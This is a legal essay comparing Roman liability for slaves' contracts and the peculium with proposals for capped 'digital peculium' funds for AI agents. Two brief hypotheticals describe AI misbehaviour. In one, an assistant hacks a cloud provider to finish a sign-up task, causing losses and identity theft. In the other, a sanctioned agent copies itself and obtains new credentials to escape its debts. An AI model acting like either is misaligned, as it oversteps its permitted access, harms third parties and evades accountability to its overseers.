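# Roman liability for slaves' contracts and the peculium as models for AI agent liability

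## How Roman law made masters liable for their slaves' contracts

An AI agent is software that takes actions, such as buying goods or agreeing to contract terms, without a person approving each step. It owns nothing and nobody can sue it, so when one of its contracts goes wrong, the other party must find a person or company to pay. Since 2008 several legal scholars, especially Ugo Pagallo in *The Laws of Robots* (2013), have looked to the rules Roman magistrates used to hold masters liable for their slaves' contracts for a way to decide who pays and how much.

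Those rules developed within an institution that treated human beings as property. *Serviles personae in Roman Law* (Pelloso 2018) begins with a tablet from late first-century London that records the sale of a girl, Fortunata, with a warranty against defects. Her buyer, Vegetus, was himself a slave, and his master Montanus was a slave of the emperor. Lawsuits over such dealings protected the people who traded with slaves and, to a degree, the masters, but gave the slaves no claim against anyone.

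### Why traders had reason to refuse

Under the civil law, the old law of Roman citizens, a slave could not own property or take part in a lawsuit, and a contract bound only the people who had made it. The master nevertheless acquired whatever the slave acquired. If a slave sold oil on credit, the master could sue the buyer for the price, but a buyer who paid in advance and never received the oil had nobody to sue. In SCL's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008), the solicitor Andrew Katz describes this as a basic form of agency in which the master took the benefit of the slave's contract without its burden. In *The Digest or Pandects* (Scott's translation, 1932), the anthology of legal writing that the emperor Justinian issued in AD 533, the jurist Ulpian explains that a slave cannot owe anything, and that people who speak of a slave's debts are misusing a legal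 word to describe a fact.

The gap mattered more after the second century BC, when conquest brought large numbers of captives to Italy and heads of households handed more of their business to slaves. Traders were reluctant to deal with slaves because nothing assured them that the master would honour the terms, according to Heine and Quintavalla (2023) in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*. Employing a free assistant instead did not solve the problem for the employer, and a slave was the closest thing to an agent that a Roman business could have. Schmaal (2026) explains in a review of Edward Cohen's *Roman Inequality* that Roman law had no general law of agency, so a free person who made an agreement for someone else was personally liable for it.

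An archive from Puteoli, a port on the Bay of Naples, contains an example of this trade. Pelloso describes how Gaius Novius Eunus, a dealer in grain and pulses, borrowed 10,000 sesterces from Hesicus, a slave whose master was away. A few days later Eunus borrowed 3,000 more and pledged Alexandrian wheat as security. Hesicus then took over the lease of the warehouse space where the wheat was stored. The other party to the lease, Diognetus, was also a slave.

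The praetor, the magistrate in charge of lawsuits, provided the remedy. He could not make a slave capable of owing money, but he decided which claims went before a judge, and his edict listed cases in which a slave's creditor could sue the master. Modern scholars call these six lawsuits the adjectitious actions (*actiones adiecticiae qualitatis*), meaning roughly that they were added on. The jurist Paul likewise wrote that the edict on ships gave the creditor a further claim without taking away an existing one. Gaius describes all six in *Gai Institvtiones or Institutes of Roman Law*, a student textbook of about AD 160, but scholars still dispute the order in which the praetors introduced them.

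Two of the actions depend on the peculium, property that a master let a slave manage as if it were the slave's own, though the master still legally owned it. A peculium could include land, goods, claims against debtors and other slaves.

| Action | What triggers it | What the master owes |
|---|---|---|
| *Actio institoria* | The master put the slave in charge of a shop or other business, and the contract concerned that business | The whole debt |
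| *Actio exercitoria* | The master put the slave in charge of a ship, and the contract concerned the ship | The whole debt |
| *Actio quod iussu* | The master ordered the contract or ratified it afterwards | The whole debt |
| *Actio de peculio* | The slave made the contract, with or without the master's consent | The debt, up to the value of the peculium after subtracting what the slave owes the master |
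| *Actio de in rem verso* | What the slave obtained went into the master's affairs | The debt, up to the amount the master gained |
| *Actio tributoria* | The slave traded with the peculium and the master knew | A proportionate share of the trading stock and its profits |

Fathers faced the same six actions for the contracts of sons and daughters in their power, because a son owned nothing while his father lived. Pelloso points out that even a consul, the highest magistrate of the Republic, could be in his father's power. A creditor could also sue the son himself for the whole debt, but could never sue a slave.

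### Orders, appointments and shop signs

Gaius explains that a master had to pay in full on a contract he had ordered because the counterparty was relying on the master's credit and hardly at all on the slave's. The master could give the counterparty the order by letter, by messenger or by word of mouth, and could withdraw it until the slave incurred the debt. The master's signature on the slave's written contract was enough, and so was his later approval. Pelloso explains the warehouse lease at Puteoli as a case of later approval, in which Diognetus's master ratified what his slave had done. Heine and Quintavalla associate the order with a single transaction and the appointment with a standing job as manager. That fits the usual cases, although Ulpian also accepted a general order, in which a master invited people to do whatever business they liked with his slave Stichus at the master's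 risk.

Appointment (*praepositio*) was the master's act of putting someone in charge of a business or ship, and Gaius treated it as consent given in advance. The jurists applied it broadly, counting as managers slaves who bought grain, lent money, drove mules or carried clothing from house to house for a draper. A baker who regularly sent a slave out to sell bread was liable if the slave took advance payment for daily deliveries and then failed to make them. The appointee could be slave or free, male or female, adult or child, and a master who appointed a child was responsible for that choice.

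The jurists extended liability further for ships. Ulpian reasoned that someone dealing with a shopkeeper has time to ask about his standing, but someone supplying a ship in port often has neither the time nor the place to do so. So if the captain appointed a substitute, the substitute's contracts bound the ship's operator, even if the operator had expressly forbidden the captain to appoint that man.

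The terms of the appointment limited this liability. A master who appointed a slave to buy was not liable if the slave sold. If the owner of a ship appointed a captain to hire it out for vegetables or hemp, and the captain took on marble, the contract did not bind the owner. Loans caused more trouble because a lender cannot easily see where the money goes. The jurist Africanus required the lender to know that the ship needed repairs, and a lender who lent far more than the repairs required could not recover in full. Nor should he lend for a new sail on an island where nobody could buy one. But he did not have to prove that the captain spent the money on the ship. If the captain borrowed honestly for repairs and later kept the money for himself, the owner bore the loss because he had chosen the captain.

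A master could also avoid liability to the public by posting a notice at the shop that nobody was to contract with the slave. Ulpian (Digest 14.3.11) required the notice to be in plain letters, readable from the ground, in a conspicuous spot in front of the shop, and in Greek or Latin according to the place. A customer could not then object that he was illiterate or had not noticed it. The master had to keep the notice up permanently. If rain or age destroyed it, or a passer-by took it down, he was liable as though he had never posted it. The same was true if the slave removed it to deceive a customer, unless the customer had joined in the fraud. A master who kept changing whom he excluded could not rely on any of the exclusions.

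Paul discusses a shop sign forbidding any business with a slave named Januarius, and concludes that it released the master only from the *actio institoria*. A creditor could still sue on the peculium, because that action did not depend on the master's consent.

### When liability stopped at a fund

Roman judgments were always for a sum of money, and the praetor could set a maximum in his instructions to the judge. A judge who awarded more became liable himself. Gaius treats the claim on the peculium and the claim on the master's gain as one action with two limits, which the judge considered in order. In his example, a slave borrows 10,000 sesterces from Titius, pays 5,000 of it to one of the master's creditors and spends the rest on something else. The master owes Titius the first 5,000 regardless of how much is in the peculium, and the other 5,000 only up to the peculium's value.

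The master counted as having gained if the slave's spending on his affairs was necessary or useful, or if he had approved it. Grain for the household counted, but decorative stucco on the master's house did not unless he had agreed to it. If he had not agreed, he still had to let the creditor remove the stucco, as long as that would not harm the building. The master owed the cost even if the benefit did not last, as when a slave shored up a wall that later fell down.

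The judge valued the peculium at the time of judgment, so a claim could succeed even if the fund was empty when the lawsuit began. A creditor who recovered only part of the debt could sue again if the fund grew. In valuing the peculium, the judge first subtracted whatever the slave owed the master, including losses from the slave's thefts. Ulpian justified this deduction with the legal fiction that the master, as the most diligent creditor, had already collected from his own slave. Among the other creditors, the first to obtain judgment took priority.

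Katz asks what stopped a master from taking back the peculium when a creditor appeared. According to *The Digest or Pandects*, a master could withdraw it at will, but if he did so to cheat creditors, the judge counted the missing property as though it were still there. Paying off another creditor did not count as fraud. Katz also asks how a counterparty could know the size of the peculium or how many other people had claims on it. A trader could inspect the shop but not the slave's account with the master, and the jurists seem to have offered no remedy for this.

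The *actio tributoria* removed the master's privilege if he knew that the slave was trading with the peculium and did not object. He then had to share the stock and its profits with the trade creditors in proportion to what the slave owed each of them, counting himself as one more creditor. The master carried out the division himself, and a creditor who complained of getting too little could bring the action. It reached only the trading stock, so a creditor might do better under *de peculio* if most of the peculium was in other property. The creditor had to choose between the two actions for each claim.

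Suppose the whole peculium is trading stock worth 10,000 sesterces and the master knows of the trade. The slave owes the master 4,000, creditor A 8,000 and creditor B 4,000. Under *de peculio* the master first deducts his 4,000, leaving 6,000. If A obtains judgment first, A takes all 6,000 and B gets nothing. Under *tributoria* the claims total 16,000 against stock of 10,000, so each claimant receives 62.5 per cent of his claim. A gets 5,000, B gets 2,500 and the master keeps 2,500. If the master had instead appointed the slave as manager of the business, he would owe A and B their full 12,000, which is 2,000 more than the stock is worth, and would also lose his own 4,000. The jurist Julian gave a similar example in gold pieces, with stock of thirty and three claims of fifteen, in which each claimant received ten.

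A would rather race for judgment under the *actio de peculio*, and B would rather have the stock divided. Both would prefer the *actio institoria*, and Gaius remarks that nobody who could recover the whole debt would be foolish enough to bother proving what was in a peculium. On these figures, the master does better the less he is involved in the trade. He is liable for the whole debt if he puts the slave in charge, loses his right to be paid before the other creditors if he merely knows about the trade, and keeps that right if he knows nothing about it.

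### Was the peculium a company?

A master who gave a slave 10,000 sesterces to trade with, and otherwise took no part in the business, could lose that sum and no more. Abatino, Dari-Mattiacci and Perotti (2011), in *Depersonalization of business in ancient Rome*, call the slave-run business a functional equivalent of the modern corporation, though they concede that the two were radically different in law. They argue that the Romans separated a business from its owner in practice by building it around someone whom the law did not count as a person. Schmaal reports Cohen's view that the jurists knowingly treated the peculium as if it were a free person's estate, because commerce ran better that way. They never admitted that it was anything but a peculium, and the slave's status did not change.

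Limited liability, which protects the owners' personal wealth from the firm's creditors, is only half of what separates a company from its owners. The other half is what *Law and the Rise of the Firm* (Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire, 2006) calls entity shielding, which protects the firm's assets from the owners' personal creditors. The paper considers entity shielding the more important of the two, both economically and historically, and tests this idea on four periods, including ancient Rome. *Incomplete Organizations* (Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire, 2014), a later study of Rome, finds that the peculium did not give business creditors the first claim on business assets.

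The rules in Gaius and the Digest support them. The stock in the slave's shop belonged to the master. Under *de peculio* the master's own claims were deducted before any supplier was paid, and the *actio tributoria* only ranked suppliers equally with him. The jurists came closest to a separate business fund in Ulpian's ruling on a slave with two shops. Each shop's creditors shared only in that shop's stock, since otherwise one group would be paid from the other's goods. The ruling protected each group from the other but did not rank either ahead of the master.

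A peculium was also less permanent than a company, which owns its assets, appears in court under its own name and carries on when shareholders sell. A peculium ended when the master withdrew it. If the slave died, or the master sold or freed him, creditors had a year to bring their claim against that master. Several investors could pool their money by owning a slave jointly, but a creditor could then sue any one of them on the peculium for the entire debt, and that owner had to recover the others' shares from them. In an abstract posted in Legal History Blog's *Fleckner on Roman Business Associations* (2014), Andreas Fleckner counts the peculium of a jointly owned slave among three Roman forms of joint venture, none of which led to large firms with publicly traded shares. He attributes this partly to instability, which made it hard to commit capital for long. The comparison with a corporation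 is therefore reasonable for one master, one shop and short-term credit, but gets weaker as the business needs more investors or more time.

A Roman master who appointed his slave as manager lost the cap on his liability and was liable for the whole debt, whereas shareholders can appoint a company's directors and still risk only what they invested.

### Wrongs as opposed to contracts

All six actions were for people who had chosen to deal with the slave. People whom a slave robbed, assaulted or otherwise injured had a separate remedy, called noxal liability. The victim sued the master, who could either pay the damages or cap his loss by handing over the slave. Gaius defends this choice on the ground that a slave's misdeed should not cost the master more than the slave's body.

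It was a crude measure of compensation. Katz observes that the slave's value had no connection with the size of the harm, and adds that in practice master and victim generally settled for money. The claim also followed the slave, so if the master sold him, the victim had to sue the buyer, and if the master freed him, the victim sued the former slave directly. A slave's wrong against his own master created no legal claim.

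Ulpian distinguished contracts from wrongs most clearly in the case of a ship. Whoever appoints a captain invites the public to contract with him, and so is bound by the captain's contracts. Hiring sailors is no such invitation, so a contract with a sailor gives no claim against the person running the ship, though that person is liable for wrongs the crew commit on board. The same act could give rise to both kinds of claim. When an undertaker's slave robbed a corpse he was preparing for burial, the jurist Labeo allowed a claim modelled on the *actio institoria* as well as suits for theft and injury.

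A master's liability for his slave's wrongs could also reduce the peculium. In *The Digest or Pandects*, Ulpian allows a master who paid the damages to subtract the payment from the peculium, which left less for the people who had sold the slave goods or lent him money. A master who handed over the slave instead could deduct nothing.

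## Pagallo's proposal for a digital peculium

Someone selling to a Roman slave could not find out how much was in the peculium or who else had a claim on it. In a 2008 article for the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), Andrew Katz proposes a similar fund for software agents, and much of the detail concerns how to make this information available to those who deal with them.

### Katz's register

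Katz starts with an agent that malfunctions and overpays for everything it buys. Either the sellers can collect the inflated prices from the agent's owner, or the owner can refuse to pay because the sellers should have noticed the problem. Members of a closed exchange can settle this in advance in a framework agreement. Katz objects that such exchanges exclude most traders and so lose many possible deals, since the number of possible deals grows with the square of the number of participants.

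Katz's alternative is a voluntary register. An owner who doesn't join is either strictly liable for whatever the agent does or liable under existing law. An owner who joins must ring-fence a fund, and in return their liability is capped. The register lists the owner, the size of the fund and the most that the agent could still owe on its open contracts. A bank or insurer backs the fund. It would probably require the full sum on deposit at first, but could accept an annual premium in place of part of the deposit once it had seen how risky the agent was. Katz would probably lift the cap for fraud, and for dangerous goods that kill or injure someone.

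Suppose an agent has a fund of €10,000 and two open contracts, on which it could owe at most €4,000 and €3,000. A third trader who checks the register sees that only €3,000 is free, and can turn down a deal worth €5,000. When the first contract ends and both sides report that they are satisfied, or when the time limit for claims passes, the €4,000 becomes free again. Katz admits that keeping these entries up to date is the most problematic part of the scheme. But the scheme would end the Roman race for judgment, because each counterparty's share is reserved from the day of the contract.

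### Killers, fridges and slaves

*Killers, fridges, and slaves* (Pagallo 2011) brought Katz's idea into the law of robotics. Pagallo, a law professor in Turin, rejects the comparison with killers for criminal law, because robots lack the intentions that it punishes. He finds the comparison with fridges too simple for machines that learn from experience and negotiate on someone's behalf. The remaining comparison is with Roman slaves, whose contracts other people relied on, though Pagallo adds that he is not recommending that anyone treat robots as slaves.

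Pagallo's main argument for the fund is that many people would not use robots at all if they had to pay for everything their robots did. A fund would limit what owners could lose and still give counterparties something to collect. He also suggests applying the same cap to accidents, so that an owner would pay up to the value of the robot's "portfolio", perhaps with compulsory insurance as well.

Pagallo writes that a master's liability was usually limited to the peculium, and he lists the *actio institoria* and *actio exercitoria* among the lawsuits that went with it. This is imprecise on an important point, because in both of those actions the master owed the whole debt, since he had put the slave in charge. A company that has an AI agent do its purchasing is in a very similar position, so the closest Roman precedent is full liability.

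### The argument of *The Laws of Robots*

Pagallo, in *The Laws of Robots*, develops the case at book length and calls the fund a digital peculium. His main example in contract law is the robo-trader, software that buys and sells for its user. The argument has four steps:

1. If the law treats a robot as a mere tool, every contract the robot makes binds its user, mistakes included.
2. That rule puts some losses on the wrong person and deters people from using worthwhile robots.
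3. The law should protect users from ruin by their robots, and should also let counterparties rely on the deals that robots make.
4. A fund dedicated to the robot does both.

To show that the wrong person bears the losses, Pagallo borrows a table of errors from Samir Chopra and Laurence White's *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). The examples below all vary one invented case, in which a company tells its agent to keep the office supplied with printer toner and the agent orders 4,000 cartridges.

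| Type of error | What goes wrong | The toner order |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agent follows its instructions, but they do not capture what the deployer wanted | The company set a maximum price and forgot to set a maximum quantity |
| Induction | The agent has discretion and draws the wrong lesson from earlier decisions | The company approved a large order last December, and the agent infers that it likes large orders |
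| Malfunction | A fault stops the agent from carrying out sound instructions | The software sends an order for 40 cartridges a hundred times |

Under the tool rule, the company pays in every case. Chopra and White instead ask who could have prevented the error at the lowest cost. If the company forgot to set a quantity, that is plainly the company. If the software was faulty, it is more likely the developer, though a seller who receives a hundred identical orders in a minute might also be expected to call the company to check. Responsibility is hardest to assign when the agent makes a wrong inference, because the company never wrote the rule that the agent followed and the developer never saw the company's orders.

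This is a good argument for letting the company recover some of its losses from the developer, but a much weaker one for a cap. If the order comes to €40,000 and the agent's fund holds €15,000, the cap prevents the seller from claiming the other €25,000, although in most versions of the example the seller is the party least able to prevent the mistake. Katz's register offers a partial answer, because a seller who can see the €15,000 limit can ask for payment in advance or decline the order. Without disclosure of this kind, the fourth step of Pagallo's argument does not follow from the second.

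The claim about deterrence is a prediction, and the evidence since 2013 is mixed. Companies now deploy AI agents commercially without any digital peculium, so full liability has evidently not deterred everyone, but nobody knows how many uses it has prevented.

### Who is the debtor?

The book does not clearly separate two proposals. In one, the human remains liable for the robot's contracts, but only up to the value of the robot's fund, possibly with compulsory insurance added. In the other, only the robot is liable, and the humans behind it are released from liability. Both proposals already appear in the 2011 article, where Pagallo first limits the owner's liability to the robot's portfolio and later raises the possibility of treating robots as "legally liable for what they do with the peculium of their owners".

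As long as the fund is intact, the choice makes little difference to a creditor. One of Pagallo's examples is i-Jeeves, a digital assistant that books travel. If i-Jeeves has a fund of €5,000 and reserves €8,000 worth of non-refundable hotel rooms for the wrong month, the hotel can collect €5,000 under either proposal.

The result would also differ if the owner had anticipated the claim and moved €3,000 out of the fund. If the owner is the debtor, the hotel can sue the owner, and a court could count the €3,000 as still in the fund, as a Roman judge would have done. If i-Jeeves is the only debtor, the hotel collects €2,000 and needs a separate legal ground to pursue the owner. The version that releases the owner therefore needs many more rules about who must fill the fund, who may take money out and who appears in court. Company law has rules of this kind, but the Roman peculium does not supply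 them.

Another of Pagallo's examples, the AI chauffeur, extends the proposal beyond contracts. A passenger who hires a self-driving car is a counterparty, but a pedestrian hit by the car is an outside victim, someone harmed without having chosen to deal with the AI agent. Pagallo had conceded in 2011 that accidents fell outside the peculium, and the Romans handled them through different lawsuits. He takes his modern model from the 1952 Rome Convention, a treaty on damage that foreign aircraft cause to people and property on the ground. It limits the aircraft operator's liability, with higher limits for heavier aircraft.

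The treaty improves on a peculium in one respect, because the law fixes the limit and an operator cannot lower it by keeping a small fund. Weight is a rough guide to how much damage a falling aircraft will do, and it would work tolerably for delivery robots. But software that trades shares or books hotels has no weight, so a legislator would need another measure, such as the value of the transactions the agent may enter into. Consent also matters, because the hotel could in principle look up i-Jeeves's fund before accepting the booking, whereas the pedestrian had no such opportunity.

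Pagallo would base the size of the digital peculium on future data about the risks of each kind of robot. That is sensible enough for a book written in 2013, but the proposal therefore contains no figure to check against actual losses.

Pagallo's discussion of public notice draws on the Roman rules on shop signs, which come from the law on appointed managers, not the law on the peculium. Those rules do indirectly produce the result he wants, since a master who has warned the public is liable only up to the value of the peculium. But the sign did not disclose how much the peculium contained, and it warned people not to do business with the slave. A company is unlikely to want such a warning on its sales agent. Katz's register is a better model for a notice that would help a counterparty decide whether to do business.

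### Does current law bind the deployer to everything?

The first step of the argument is a claim about law that can now be tested against an international text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting. The United Nations trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), adopted it in 2024 and has published it with a guide for legislators. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but this one shows what a large group of governments could agree on.

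Article 7 lets the parties agree on who an automated system's actions are attributed to. If they have not agreed, it attributes each action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. According to the guide, a court can identify that person by considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person need not have known about the particular action, and cannot avoid attribution merely because the result was unexpected. The guide calls automated systems "tools with no independent will or legal personality" and starts from the principle that a business using one bears the risk of its output. So far this is very close to the rule that Pagallo criticises.

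Attribution only identifies the person behind the output. Ordinary contract law, including its rules on mistake, then decides what that person owes. Article 8, which countries may leave out, prevents a counterparty from relying on an action if the deployer could not reasonably have expected it and the counterparty knew, or should have known, that the deployer did not expect it.

Article 8 would settle most of Katz's overpayment problem. If the toner agent offers €900 for a €10 cartridge, the seller must realise that something is wrong and cannot hold the company to the price. If the agent orders 4,000 cartridges at the usual price from a wholesaler who fills such orders every day, the wholesaler has no reason for suspicion and the contract stands. Chopra and White's categories concern the source of a mistake, but Article 8 depends on what each side could have expected or noticed, whatever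 the source. The guide applies it to programming errors, transmission errors and outside interference, and also to systems that work as designed but produce unexpected results.

Pagallo's first step is therefore too strong in countries that have Article 8 or a similar doctrine of mistake. It still holds for mistakes the counterparty could not have noticed. A cap is hardest to defend in those cases, because the unpaid counterparty was not careless. It is uncertain how much Article 8 will help deployers, because a seller could argue that anyone who deploys a system known to be unpredictable should reasonably expect odd results. If courts agreed, the article would seldom apply.

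Businesses can also agree on a cap by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) presents draft terms for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved them. Standard terms that any company can use would avoid the entry barriers that Katz disliked in closed exchanges. Two companies could agree to limit their liability to a fund without waiting for a statute, but their contract could not limit the rights of a pedestrian, who is not a party to it.

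### Does the fund need a legal person?

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights, property and duties in one's own name and to sue and be sued. Companies have it, but AI agents do not. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland argues from British, Australian and American agency law that, without legal personhood, an AI system cannot agree to anything in the legal sense, hold property, act as a trustee or bear responsibility.

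If McCullagh is right, the version of the digital peculium in which the robot alone is liable cannot work under existing law, because the robot can neither own the fund nor owe the debt. The version in which the human is liable up to the value of the fund avoids this problem. The Roman peculium always belonged to the master, and a deployer could likewise still own money that the law reserves for the agent's creditors. McCullagh instead supports considering strict liability or mandatory insurance, out of concern for people who suffer losses when a third party hacks an AI system, often without any fault by the developer or deployer.

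A legislature could make robots legal persons. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated ones, and in April 2018 a group of AI and robotics experts published an open letter against the idea. In *Apples, oranges, robots*, Pagallo (2018) argues that both sides had confused legal persons with what he calls accountable agents. A legal person has rights and duties of its own, while an accountable agent can create rights and obligations through its dealings and need not be a legal person. His examples include Roman slaves and the European Union, which operated for almost two decades before it acquired legal personhood.

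The distinction is useful, but it helps the case for robots less than Pagallo suggests. A creditor could enforce debts from a slave's contracts only against the master. The European Union could manage without personhood partly because the European Community, which formed part of it and had its own budget, was already a legal person. In both cases another legal person could own the money and appear in court. Pagallo's examples therefore support a fund with a human debtor behind it, but not a proposal that releases the humans from liability.

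He also discusses the objection that people would use robots as shields against liability, and that a robot with an empty account would have nothing to lose. He accepts that the danger is real and treats it as an empirical matter, to be settled by trying out registers, insurance and forms of peculium. He points to Japan's special zones for testing robots, including one the government set up in Tsukuba in 2011. By this stage Pagallo is more cautious than in the book. He still finds the Roman parallel fruitful, but says his conclusions do not suggest adopting any Roman solution.

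In the same year, the Japanese legal scholar Takashi Izumo defended the digital peculium in *Digital Specific Property of Robots*, arguing that it makes personhood unnecessary. Izumo compares the Roman rules with possible regulations for a driverless taxi and finds two advantages. A robot could have its own digital peculium without being a person, and legislators could reuse the detailed Roman rules for protecting masters and creditors without upsetting the current legal system. The first advantage holds only if "its own" has the Roman meaning, money that the robot manages but someone else owns. Izumo regards the arrangement as temporary, a "chrysalis" for supervising robots until they become fully autonomous.

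*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), the most recent version of the proposal, uses the fund and legal personhood for different purposes. It proposes a digital peculium for AI agents that have an identifiable owner or guardian. This would work like an escrow account, with registered capital or insurance to cover losses an agent might cause. Leibo and colleagues worry that an owner could otherwise escape liability by saying that he neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. For contracts, Article 7 of the Model Law already rules out much of that defence, at least in countries that enact it.

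Leibo and colleagues reserve personhood for agents with no owner anyone can find. Their example is an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They compare it to a ship, which a court can seize and sell to pay a claim when the shipowner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court could similarly take the agent's working capital or cancel the registration that allows it to trade.

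A peculium does not help in that situation, because it presupposes a master whom the creditor can sue. Personhood would allow the creditor to sue the AI agent itself, but a sanctioned agent, unlike a ship, might copy itself, obtain new credentials and leave its debts with the old registration. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a phoenix company, a business that its owners close and reopen under another name to escape its creditors. Their remedies include tying each agent's identity to a human operator where there is one, and requiring a substantial deposit that the agent forfeits if it breaks the rules.

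## Whether a capped fund works better than insurance or a compensation fund

A digital peculium is one of several ways to make sure money is available when an AI agent causes a loss. A deployer could also put a spending limit on the agent's account, run the agent through a limited company, buy insurance, or pay into a fund shared with other deployers. These arrangements are easy to confuse because each attaches a sum of money to the agent, but they differ in who pays, how much, and whether creditors can pursue the deployer's other assets once that sum runs out.

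| Arrangement | Who pays | Up to what sum | Are the deployer's other assets safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital peculium | The deployer, from the agent's fund | The value of the fund | Yes |
| Spending limit | The deployer | The whole debt | No |
| Limited company | The company that runs the agent | Everything the company owns | No, but its shareholders' assets are |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, then the deployer | The policy limit from the insurer, the rest from the deployer | No, unless the law also caps liability |
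| Shared compensation fund | Everyone who contributes to the fund | Whatever the fund's rules allow | No, unless contributors get limited liability in return |

A spending limit protects the deployer least. If a company gives its toner agent a payment card with a €5,000 limit, the agent can still order €40,000 worth of toner on thirty days' credit, and the company owes €40,000. The limit also doesn't help when the agent harms someone in another way. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the hypothetical example of Alice, whose assistant has her card details and a payment limit. She asks it to sign her up for a popular class at midnight. The document with her details is offline, so the agent hacks into the cloud provider that hosts it. The provider loses business and some of its other customers fall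 victim to identity theft, but the payment limit doesn't cap these losses because none of them is charged to Alice's card.

A limited company is the closest of the four to a peculium, but it risks everything it owns, including retained profits. A business that already trades as a company gains no extra protection unless it moves the agent into a subsidiary. It then risks only what it put into the subsidiary, much like a Roman master who stayed out of his slave's trade.

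### What a cap does to precautions

Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a loss of €100,000, and a precaution costing €400 a year would halve that chance. The precaution reduces the expected annual loss from €1,000 to €500, so it is worth buying. A deployer who is liable for the whole loss and can pay it will buy the precaution.

If liability stops at a fund of €20,000, the precaution lowers the deployer's expected payment only from €200 to €100, so the deployer has no financial reason to spend €400 on it. The other €400 of benefit would go to the people who bear the unpaid part of the loss, and they have no say in the decision. On these figures, the fund would have to hold €80,000 before the precaution paid for itself for the deployer.

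Full liability does not solve the problem if the deployer has only €20,000 to lose, which is one reason for making insurance compulsory. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), by an expert group set up by the European Commission, cites the economist Michael Faure on this point. Lawyers tend to see liability insurance as protection for victims, while economists also value it as a way to correct weak incentives.

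Insurance restores the incentive only if the insurer can tell whether the deployer has taken the precaution. Leaving aside its costs and profit, an insurer covering the full loss would then charge €1,000 without the precaution and €500 with it, so the deployer would again save €500 by spending €400. If the insurer cannot tell, the premium is the same either way and the deployer saves nothing, so the incentive is even weaker than under the capped fund. The insurer could make the deployer pay the first €20,000 of any loss, but the precaution would then save the deployer only €100, the same as under the capped fund.

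A shared compensation fund has the same problem. If 1,000 deployers each contribute a flat €1,000 a year, a deployer who takes the precaution reduces the fund's expected payments by €500, but their own share of that saving is 50 cents. The fund could charge careful deployers less, or recover money from careless ones, but it would have to tell them apart.

### Who can look inside the fund

A counterparty who knows about the cap can restore much of the deployer's incentive to take precautions. Suppose a wholesaler stands to lose the €100,000 and can see that the agent's fund holds €20,000. It has a 1 per cent chance of losing the other €80,000, so it adds €800 to the price. If the deployer can show that it has taken the precaution, which halves the risk, the wholesaler adds only €400. The precaution also cuts the deployer's own expected payments by €100, so it saves the deployer €500 in total,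 the same as under full liability. The wholesaler could also insist on a bank guarantee.

An outside victim cannot do any of this. The European Parliament (2020) observed that people harmed by AI in public spaces will often not know that an AI system is operating, and will have no contract with its operator. A public register would not help a pedestrian in this position. The European Parliament (2017) had earlier suggested one much like Katz's, in which anyone interacting with a robot could look up its fund, the limits on its liability for property damage and the names of the contributors.

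Some people fall between these groups. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch 2025) contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous car with a hospital patient who is unknowingly subjected to AI. The patient deals with the hospital but never agreed to rely on the software. Consumers may know about a cap but be unable to change it, since they usually have to accept a company's standard terms. IMDA's working group worried that this would leave consumers with most of the risk. A contract therefore justifies a cap only if the other party knows the limit and can refuse the deal or change its terms.

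### The case for a cap

Pagallo's argument that a cap encourages people to use AI holds for some agents. Suppose the agent in the example earns its deployer €3,000 a year. Even without the precaution, it does more good than harm, since the expected loss is €1,000. A shopkeeper with €60,000 in savings might still refuse to use it because of the 1 per cent chance of ruin. With a €20,000 cap, the shopkeeper can use it without that risk.

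The same cap would also make some harmful deployments profitable. If an agent earns €600 a year but causes expected losses of €1,000, its deployer would expect to pay only €200 of those losses, leaving other people to bear €800. Insurance for the whole loss would also reassure the shopkeeper, but its €1,000 premium would make the €600 agent unprofitable. The argument from deployment is therefore strongest where full insurance is unavailable.

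A cap can also help make insurance available. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies warned that insurers may refuse to cover a new technology whose risks they cannot calculate, in which case compulsory insurance would amount to a ban. With a fixed maximum, the insurer knows the most it could have to pay. The group noted that such maximums are common in strict liability. In return for the cap, the victim there does not have to prove fault. A seller who already has a full contractual claim against the deployer gives up part of it under a digital peculium, and would need some other advantage in exchange.

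The advantage of a capped fund might be speed, because money in a ring-fenced fund is easier to collect than a judgment against a deployer who has moved abroad or gone bankrupt. But if a hotel and the owner of the AI agent i-Jeeves disagree about which month the owner asked for, someone still has to decide who is right before the fund pays. No-fault compensation avoids more of this delay. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes it as a net that helps victims quickly because they do not have to show who was to blame.

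Quick payment does not require a cap, either. The expert group also considered letting operators provide other financial security instead of insurance. A deployer could deposit €20,000 for immediate claims and remain liable for anything above that amount. The fund would be a minimum for creditors, and the deployer would still have a reason to take the €400 precaution if it had other assets to lose.

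### Many agents, one model

The examples so far have involved one agent and one fund. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank examines what happens when there are many agents and funds (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). Zucca writes about legal personhood with limited liability, but most of the argument also applies to a digital peculium, because both cap liability at the money set aside.

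Creating another AI entity costs almost nothing, so an owner can divide one business among many thinly funded entities. Suppose a company runs ten agents with a single fund of €200,000. If one agent causes a loss of €100,000, the fund covers it. If the company instead gives each agent its own entity with €20,000, it has set aside the same total, but the victim receives only €20,000. With two agents in each entity, the victim would receive €40,000. Requiring every entity to hold some minimum capital does little to help, and Zucca finds that even entities with a few agents preserve most of the owner's protection from liability.

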